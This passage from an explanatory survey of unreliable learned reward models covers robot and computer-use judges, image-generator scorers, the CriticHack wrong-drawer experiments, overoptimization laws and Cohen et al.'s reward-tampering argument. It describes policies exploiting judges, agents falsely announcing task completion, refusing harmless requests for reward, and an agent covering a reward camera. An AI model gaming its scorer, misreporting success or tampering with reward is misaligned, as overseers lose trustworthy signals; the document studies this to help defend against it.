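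Liang and colleagues also report false successes in RoboReward. When they used its 4-billion-parameter version to train a real robot, it frequently gave the highest grade when the robot did an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt early and rewarded it. In another example, RoboReward kept its progress estimate high after a robot dropped the marker it was carrying to a pen holder.

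These reports come from a rival team, which doesn't say how often the errors occurred. The test also used the less accurate of the two RoboReward models, and used it to decide when to stop an attempt, although Lee and colleagues had designed it to grade finished attempts. Still, the wrong-object error is notable because RoboReward's training included many videos with deliberately wrong instructions. The error may have occurred because Lee and colleagues kept the model's image-processing part fixed during training, so the extra examples could change how the model used visual features but not the features themselves.

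### Judges of computer-use agents

An agent that operates a computer leaves screenshots and the text of its actions and reasoning as evidence. A judge usually gets both, so it is partly scoring the agent's own account of its work.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested how well VLMs judge this evidence. They had agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families carry out tasks on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three people independently labelled each run a success or a failure after reading all of it, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. A run counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the computer, even if the answer was right. The resulting dataset, published in July 2026, contains 1,019 runs, of which 43% succeeded.

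The team then gave 27 VLMs the last five screenshots of each run, along with the text of every step, and asked whether the run had succeeded. The best, Claude-Opus-4-8, was right 89.7% of the time. Most of the others were too lenient. The table shows the share of failed runs that each of six judges accepted as successes, on the full set and on a harder subset.

| Judge | Failures accepted, full set | Failures accepted, hard subset |
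|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4-8 | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude-Haiku-4-5 | 12.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 98.5% |

A judge can also accept few failures because it is strict. Claude-Haiku-4-5 accepted few failures but rejected 19% of the real successes, compared with 9% for Claude-Opus-4-8. Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every judge and accounted for two thirds of all errors.

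How much damage such errors do depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Among accepted runs, the share that actually failed is

(1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × s].

A judge that looks reliable on a balanced benchmark can give most of its positive rewards to failures when the agent rarely succeeds. Claude-Opus-4-8 accepts 91.1% of successful runs (s = 0.911) and 11.1% of failed ones (f = 0.111). If 43% of runs succeed, as in the benchmark, about 14% of the runs it accepts are failures. If only 10% succeed and its error rates stay the same, that share rises to 52%. For Qwen3-VL-30B, it would be 83% at the same 10% success rate.

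The hard subset holds 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed, and 70% of the runs are failures. Many of the failed runs end with the agent announcing that it has finished. Claude-Opus-4-8's accuracy fell to 69.7% on this subset, and the average judge's fell to 52%. A judge that always answered "failure" would score about 70%, but it would never reward anything. Claude-Opus-4-8 recognized about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures. But because only 30% of the runs were successes, half of the runs it accepted had failed.

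The drop shows how judges handle failures that look like successes, which are the failures a policy would be rewarded for producing. Sun and colleagues selected these runs for difficulty, so the drop doesn't estimate how often judges err in ordinary use.

Cost pushes designers towards the lenient judges. Judging the full set once with Claude-Opus-4-8 cost about $100, which comes to roughly $100,000 for a million runs, and reinforcement learning can call for millions. (Sun and colleagues trained cheaper judges, called OS-Shepherd, to narrow this gap.)

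### Whether the judge follows the text or the screen

Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the weight judges give the agent's text. They tested this by changing one part of the evidence at a time. Replacing the last five screenshots with a different selection moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point and changed 5–7% of the verdicts. Rerunning the same judge on the same evidence, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9%, so the verdicts changed no more than they would by chance. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts.

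Judges depend heavily on the text, but this doesn't show that they believe it when the screen contradicts it. The action history contains real information, such as what the agent typed forty steps earlier, and a careful human judge would also do worse without it. Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, though it changed 11.6% of the verdicts. A more direct test would keep the screenshots and actions fixed and change only the agent's closing claim of success.

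Other evidence still makes the explanation plausible. On the hard subset, judges had the most trouble with failures detectable only by reading the screen, such as an agent misperceiving what it showed. They caught more of the planning errors, which show up in the text. An earlier benchmark, the Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025), also found that judges read screens poorly. Of 53 mistaken verdicts that the team analysed, 30.2% came from misunderstanding the images and 35.8% from faulty reasoning.

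The judges also overrated successful runs. Sun and colleagues had them grade how well each agent's actions matched the intent of the task, and they gave almost every run the top rating. On a measure where a constant answer would score 50%, the best judge scored 58.7%.

### When the agent draws the picture

When a scorer judges a generated image, the pixels contain everything needed to decide, for example, whether the image shows six turtles. Any gap between the implemented and the intended reward therefore comes from the scorer rather than from missing observations.

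The best-known case comes from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which used a two-step scorer to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. First, a VLM called LLaVA described the picture in words. A second program then calculated the reward by measuring how much of the prompt's meaning appeared in that description.

Some prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the generator learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA misread the lettering as the number of animals, so its description matched the prompt and the reward went up, even though no step of the process counted the turtles. Researchers call this a typographic attack, although nobody planned this one. Rough lettering was presumably easier for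 the generator to produce than exactly six animals.

In the same study, pictures of animals riding bikes or washing dishes drifted towards a cartoon style, although nothing in the reward specified that style. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may have recognized simple cartoons more easily. They also offer the more innocent explanation that animals doing such things appear mostly in illustrations, so the generator had learned to draw them that way.

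More recent scorers learn directly from people's choices between pictures. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built one from an image generator instead of a VLM and trained it on about 800,000 comparisons. They used much the same training method as for the reward predictor in the robot-hand case, but with a normal distribution in place of the Bradley–Terry formula. The scorer picked the picture that people had preferred in 71.5% of test comparisons, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for the best VLM-based scorer.

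When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on this scorer for long enough, the generator began to add people to scenes whose prompts hadn't asked for any. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic picture. The team noticed that the scorer tended to rate pictures with people more highly, and often preferred an attractive picture that departed slightly from the prompt to a plainer one that followed it exactly.

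This last preference follows from the training data. A person choosing between two pictures judges beauty and accuracy together, and the scorer reduces that judgment to one number, in which enough beauty can make up for inaccuracy. Liu and colleagues think most scorers built on large vision models share the problem, but they tested only their own for these patterns. They show examples from late in training and don't report how often the patterns occur.

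The same situation can arise when a robot practises inside a video generator. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, train robot policies on generated videos, with a VLM deciding whether each shows a success. They warn that a policy may find actions that make the generator produce a convincing video of something physically impossible. The VLM could then judge the video correctly and still reward a movement that fails on a real robot.

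### Rewards that barely look at the image

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that answer questions about images, using rewards that score the text of the answer, mostly by simple rules. In their main task, a model receives an image and a question and should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. They compared three rewards:

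- *Outcome only.* The reward checks the form of the answer and strongly favours refusing.
- *Answer-aware.* It also looks for keywords from a reference answer.
- *Evidence-aware.* It adds credit for mentioning things in the image, again by keyword, and a penalty for invented details.

Yao and colleagues sort the resulting failures into three categories. Decision hacking means choosing the response that earns a higher reward, in this case by refusing harmless requests. Evidence hacking means naming objects to get credit for visual evidence without basing the answer on the image. Reward-form hacking means repeating a high-scoring template regardless of the input.

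A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the answers after training. The table gives the share it classed as reward hacking for clearly harmless and clearly risky requests, across four model sizes (in billions of parameters).

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

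Ambiguous requests made matters worse. With the outcome-only reward, the rate for the smallest model rose to 48.1%.

Rewarding visual evidence increased hacking at every size, because a model could satisfy the keyword check by naming objects. On chart questions, where a VLM checked the evidence instead, rewarding it lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. That seems reasonable, but the comparison changes both the task and the checker, so it can't show that the checker made the difference.

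They also define a "newly rewarded failure rate", the share of hacking among answers that earned more reward than the same model's answers before reinforcement learning. In several settings this rate exceeded the overall rate, which they take as proof that training creates new failures. It shows only that gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers, since some of the earlier answers to the same questions may have been bad too.

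The judge's biases may also have affected the rates that Yao and colleagues report, as they caution. In OSReward, the same judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, accepted 45% of failed computer-use runs, though it may do better at judging answers about images.

### Four kinds of misreading

A learned scorer can reward the right movement performed on the wrong object. RoboReward, for example, gave top grades to a robot that had picked up the wrong thing. The video usually contains enough information to catch this error. Image-text similarity is especially weak at catching it, because two different tasks filmed by one camera can have more similar vectors than the same task filmed by two cameras.

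An incomplete attempt can look like a success for most of its length and then stop short or go wrong. Progress models trained only on successes learn little about telling such attempts from successful ones, and scoring an incomplete attempt as a success is the most common error among judges of computer-use agents. The scorer's input may also lack the evidence it needs. If an agent was supposed to change a setting early in a long run and the scorer sees only the last five screenshots, they may not show whether it did.

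A learned scorer can trust text over visual evidence. The text may be an agent's report that it has finished, a list of keywords in an answer, or lettering inside a picture. Text is often the easiest part of the observation for an agent to change, because claiming to have saved a file is easier than saving it. This error frequently leads scorers to accept incomplete tasks, so a count of errors by type has to separate what was wrong with the attempt from what misled the scorer.

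A learned scorer can respond to style instead of content, so that camera position, attractive rendering or the presence of people changes the score even though the task doesn't depend on them. A benchmark can miss this error when style and quality go together in its examples, as they often do in pictures that people have chosen. But a generator can learn to produce the style without the quality.

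## How optimization makes scoring errors more frequent

Training makes high-scoring attempts more common, so a scorer that wrongly rewards one attempt in ten at first can end up doing so routinely. Errors that produce low scores tend to disappear. For one common form of training, a short formula shows which errors will become more frequent.

### Reweighting by score

Training that starts from an already capable policy often includes a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving away from the starting behaviour. Let τ stand for one complete attempt at a task, π₀(τ) for its probability under the starting policy and π(τ) for its probability under the new one. Training maximizes

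Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β × Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)),

where r is the implemented reward. The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, and β is the price of moving. A low price, and so a high 1/β, means strong optimization.

The two sums combine if r(τ) is written as β × log exp(r(τ)/β). Define a new policy

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting behaviour and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize is then

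β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π_β. This policy is the starting behaviour with each attempt's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

Now group the attempts by outcome. The share of outcome c changes from p₀(c) to p₀(c) × M_c / M, where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) among attempts with that outcome and M is the average over all attempts. Under weak optimization exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the new share is roughly

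p₀(c) × [1 + (mean score of c − mean score of all attempts) / β].

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent if and only if its mean score is higher than that of the behaviour it competes with, whether or not successes score even higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. It also shows that the change in an outcome's share is proportional to p₀ × (1 − p₀), so reweighting can't amplify an error that the starting policy never makes. The argument also applies to best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A model writes n answers and a scorer picks one. An answer's weight then depends on its rank among possible answers instead of its score, and a larger n favours the top ranks more.

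### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main robot task in *CriticHack*, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained against a learned scorer. The team recorded 512 of the policy's attempts and scored each by Robometer's estimated probability of success in the last of eight video frames. The table applies the formula to those attempts with 1/β = 2, using the mean score for each outcome in place of individual scores.

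| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-drawer failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Most of the starting policy's failures achieve little and score low. As optimization makes these less frequent, successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more frequent. Robometer scores successes only 0.03 higher than wrong-drawer failures, a gap that has almost no effect at this optimization strength. At 1/β = 10, the same calculation gives 61% successes and 37% wrong-drawer failures. Reducing wrong-drawer failures to 5% would take a 1/β of about 90.

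The team then trained the policy, with 5,040 attempts per run, and measured the outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the scorers cannot access. As a control, it trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The changes are in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
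| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The error increased in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the control gave much the same result. Over all eight pairs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than the control (95% interval: 5.0 to 11.6). The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

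The third row of the table uses Robometer as its developers recommend. The agent receives a reward for progress at each step, and the episode ends early once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the 0.6 threshold accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

The effect was smaller for a second starting policy on another drawer layout. Training against Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8, whereas the control raised success by 13.3 and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. This policy had already trained against both scorers, so it is a less clean starting point. The team also compared each attempt before and after training, using the same random seed. Of the failures classed as "other" before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes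 became wrong-drawer failures.

Wrong-drawer failures also became more common on a real robot. The team ran the first starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a physical arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The failure rate rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. With so few trials, the size of the gap in wrong-drawer failures between the Robometer and control policies is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points), but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any control policy.

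### Why the scorer looked accurate

Robometer passed two checks that a careful team would run on a learned scorer. It separated successes from failures before it was used, and success rose during training.

A standard measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts Robometer reached 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, however, it reached only 0.539, and against all other failures 0.914. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Wrong-drawer failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so

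0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even a scorer that ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success would reach 0.76 here, provided it did equally well on the rest.

The error comes from matching the instruction to the wrong object. When the team scored the same videos under the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that opened the top one. Robometer's scores depend on whether the robot opened a drawer, but little on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward had the same weakness.

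### Predictions before training

The formula requires only the starting policy's attempts, so the team could use it to predict errors before training. The team did this on a second task, in which the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone.

Here a wrong stack mainly replaces a correct stack rather than a failed grasp, because the starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, and swapping the two cubes largely swaps which one it stacks. Whether optimization makes wrong stacks more frequent therefore depends mainly on how their scores compare with those of correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores when the arm stacked the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there.

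The team fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it:

- *Target first, with a nearly red decoy in second position.* Wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the team predicted that wrong stacks would increase. They went from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training on the simulator's record of success eliminated them.
- *Target second, with the nearly red decoy first.* The position with the higher scores now held the target, so the team predicted no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%.
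- *Target first, with either a nearly red or a blue decoy.* Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low. The policy chooses positions in much the same way for both decoys, and on balance the scores favoured the target's position. The team again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

The second arrangement shows why the choice of comparison matters. Wrong stacks averaged 0.52 there, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts, so the rule used for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. The team could justify a different rule because it had looked at how the starting policy chose cubes.

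### The check and the repair

*CriticHack* turns the rule into a check that a team can run before training. The team records the starting policy's attempts, labels their outcomes and scores them. The check flags the scorer if attempts with the error score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. *CriticHack* tested the check on nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and it gave the right answer in all nine. Seven of those predictions were made before training. On a real robot, where no simulator records the outcome, a person can label the videos.

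However, the check can only detect errors that somebody has already thought of and labeled. If the drawer team had only distinguished successes from failures, the check would have found nothing wrong, because all failures together averaged about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32.

The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the first policy, reweighting the starting policy's actual scores instead of the class means predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which reweighting does not account for.

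When training began from the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints. Stopping early would have limited this increase but not prevented it, and would also have reduced the gain in success.

The team's repair instead removes the rewarded mistake from the video. After each simulated attempt, it puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, renders the frames again and gives them to Robometer. Attempts that opened only the upper drawer now appear to have opened nothing, and their mean score drops from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successful attempts still score near 0.6.

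Training on the repaired reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as the control. In the stacking arrangement where errors had risen sharply, this training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

Two comparisons help explain why the reset works. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back left the error in place, so the improvement comes from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. That rule would have denied reward to 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because they had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

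The repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. It would not prevent a robot from earning a full score for opening the right drawer only partway. The evidence is limited to two simulated tasks, one of them repeated on a real robot, with at most eight training runs per reward.

### When errors hold the highest scores

In the drawer runs described so far, training turned poor attempts into both successes and errors. Stronger optimization can also replace successes with errors. As 1/β grows, exp(r/β) depends more and more on the highest scores, so an outcome's mean score matters less than how often it receives a top score.

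Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and every success scores 0.5. Failures usually score 0.1, but one in twenty mistakenly scores 1, so failures average only 0.145. At 1/β = 2, failures drop from 50% to 36% of attempts, and training seems to be working. At 1/β = 10, they make up 88% of attempts, and almost all of them are the rare kind that scores 1. The true success rate therefore rises from 50% to 64% and then falls to 12%, although the scorer hasn't changed.

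*CriticHack* reached this second regime with simpler training. It froze the drawer policy and trained only a small selector, which picks one of 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed into the policy. In two runs with the learning algorithm GRPO, the mean Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 and from 0.36 to 0.78. Out of 64 attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The same selector trained on the simulator's measure reached 54 and 58 successes, so the policy could do the task.

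These runs used the second starting policy. Among nearly 21,000 attempts by that policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-drawer failures.

### Overoptimization curves

Researchers had already seen true success rise and then fall in language models, where they call the pattern overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

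The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller scorer's own score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

- R = d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R = d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the scorer. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so going twice as far as the best stopping point wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

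Larger scorers gave smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on whether a penalty had slowed it down. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

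The gold score falls instead of levelling off, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. A scorer may have learned that longer answers are better, for example, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Their reason is that ordinary noise would not lower the gold score. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with equal variance, each extra point of score still brings half a point of true reward on average.

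That explanation is plausible, but Gao and colleagues reached it by elimination and did not test it directly. The drawer selector shows that a fall doesn't require new behaviour, since the selector only chose more often among things the frozen policy could already do. Gao and colleagues' experiment also leaves out labelling errors like those in the robot-hand case, because it treats the gold labels as correct by definition.

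*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

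σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ the spread of true rewards. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further brings no guaranteed gain. For best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as much data justifies choosing among about ten times as many answers.

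More data therefore helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model supplying the labels. The best true reward that each scorer could achieve closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(log M) grows by only 40%. For the smallest scorer, a fit to log M was almost as good (it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2%), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact form of the curve.

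### Low error and a bad policy

A scorer can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which *CriticHack* cites on this point, shows that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one available.

Suppose 99.9% of a policy's initial attempts deserve a reward of 0.5 and receive it, while the other 0.1% deserve 0 but receive 1. The scorer's mean absolute error is only 0.001, which would be excellent on any benchmark. Yet a policy that maximizes the score will make only the worthless attempts. With a KL penalty, their share depends on the penalty's strength β, and at 1/β = 20 it is 96%. The average error was small because the initial policy rarely made the attempts that the scorer got wrong. Optimization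 made those attempts more frequent.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of unreliable rewards, mentions an older theoretical result that a few states with corrupted rewards can cause nearly the worst possible regret.

It would be wrong to conclude that every error is dangerous. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient training, in which an output gains probability roughly in proportion to

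(its current probability) × (its score − the policy's average score).

Training usually makes a bad output less likely even when its score is too high, as long as that score is below the starting average. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up learning if the policy already produces it often, because it could otherwise become more likely early in training and delay progress towards a better but rarer output.

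Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very rare outputs make almost no difference over a limited period of training. For this guarantee to hold, the rarity required at the start grows exponentially with the length of training. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore take over in a long one, which is why the result is consistent with the example above.

This makes scorers hard to compare by accuracy alone. Shang and colleagues devised versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the quality of the trained language model better than plain accuracy did, but in some cases they still predicted it only weakly.

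### Random errors and errors the policy can reach

Some researchers have found that training can work with a very unreliable scorer, while others have seen a small flaw in the scorer ruin a policy. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement disappears once researchers distinguish random errors from errors that a policy can learn to cause. Their review mostly covers language models trained on mathematics and programming, where the scorer marks each answer right or wrong.

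Suppose the scorer accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability g, whatever the answer looks like. A wrong answer then earns f on average and a right one earns 1 − g. The difference is

J = 1 − f − g.

As long as J is positive, right answers earn more than wrong ones and training moves in the right direction, though more slowly than with a perfect scorer. With f = g = 0.2, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. Noise that averages to zero does not bias the training signal, and the variation it adds shrinks as the policy makes more attempts.

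Models can learn despite many random scoring errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed the reward on 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

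Random errors are fairly harmless because no kind of wrong answer earns more than another on average. But if the scorer accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, those answers all score 1, as high as right answers, and training can teach the policy to produce that word every time.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could check every answer exactly, they could add flaws to the scorer one at a time. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. False positives that the model could trigger led to several different outcomes:

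- *Answers close to the right one.* The scorer also accepted wrong answers within a set margin. After about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. With almost every attempt earning the same reward, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off.
- *Answers containing "Certainly".* The model learned to open with this word and then mostly did the sum properly. Accuracy stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect scorer.
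- *Answers containing "python".* The model learned to write something that looked like a computer program and to make up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The last two flaws are equally simple, but one rewards a habit the model can combine with doing the sum, while the other rewards a habit that replaces doing it. The most important factors were how often the model used the word at the start and how much extra reward the word brought. When a word earned the extra reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The initial error rate did not reliably predict how severe the collapse would be, and the worst collapses could start from a very low rate.

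Policies find such flaws in ordinary scorers too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that tended to accept answers opening with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. In the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Whether a policy finds a flaw depends partly on chance. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

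Optimization does not always make scoring errors more frequent. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs pass. These false positives inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but they did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy under better tests hardly changed.

Opening the wrong drawer is a reachable error. The starting policy already did it in 14% of attempts, so training only had to make it more frequent. However, most of the evidence on random and reachable errors comes from text. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the review found no training studies of agents whose work is scored over many steps.

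## Whether trained agents come to pursue the score itself

The policy in *CriticHack* came to open the wrong drawer more often without needing to know that Robometer was scoring its videos. By contrast, an agent that understood where its score came from and chose its actions to raise that score could tamper in ways that training had never rewarded. It would also have no reason to do the task once it believed that nothing was scoring it.

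Researchers call an agent that pursues the score itself a reward-seeker. They disagree about whether ordinary training produces reward-seekers, and until recently they had little evidence on the question.

### A camera pointed at a number

In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that always displays an accurate number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the digits and gives the result to the agent as its reward. The agent learns a model of how its actions lead to reward, then picks the actions that the model predicts will earn the most.

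Two models fit everything this agent has seen. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, the reward is the number the camera reads. As long as the camera has a clear view, both predict the same reward at every step, so by Bayes' rule

P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal).

The odds after training are the same as the odds before it, however long the training lasts.

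The agent can test which model is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Suppose it earns 0.7 per step without tampering, has 10,000 steps left, and would lose 7 points of reward on the test if the proximal model is wrong. If the proximal model is right, the paper adds 0.3 per step, or about 3,000 points in total. If the agent assigns probability q to the proximal model, the test is worthwhile when 3,000q is more than 7(1 − q), which is true for any q above about 0.23%.

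The test will support the proximal model, because the reward does come from the camera. From then on, the agent's best plan is to leave the paper where it is.

The designers could try to prevent this by covering the lens during training and typing in the number on the box. That would refute the idea that the camera's reading is what counts. But the reward would then reach the agent through the keyboard, and a model in which the typed number counts would fit all the data. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can rule out this kind of model, since it correctly describes how the agent gets its reward.

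### What the argument assumes

The paper states six assumptions, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models against each other costs little, whichever is right.
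5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the conclusion that the agent would cover the camera. The last two support the further claim that the outcome would be catastrophic, because the agent would keep acquiring resources to protect its reward and people who tried to stop it would fail. A robot arm bolted to a table might satisfy the first four and still do nothing worse than cover the camera with a sheet of paper.

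The third of the six assumptions seems the most open to doubt. An agent that gave the proximal model a probability of one in a million would not run the test in the example above. Nobody knows how to build in such a bias against the proximal model reliably, but nobody has shown that learned models lack one. The fourth assumption could also fail, for instance if the agent expected people to switch it off for touching the camera.

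The argument also depends on something outside the numbered list, which is that the agent plans to maximize predicted reward in the first place.

### Reward as reinforcement

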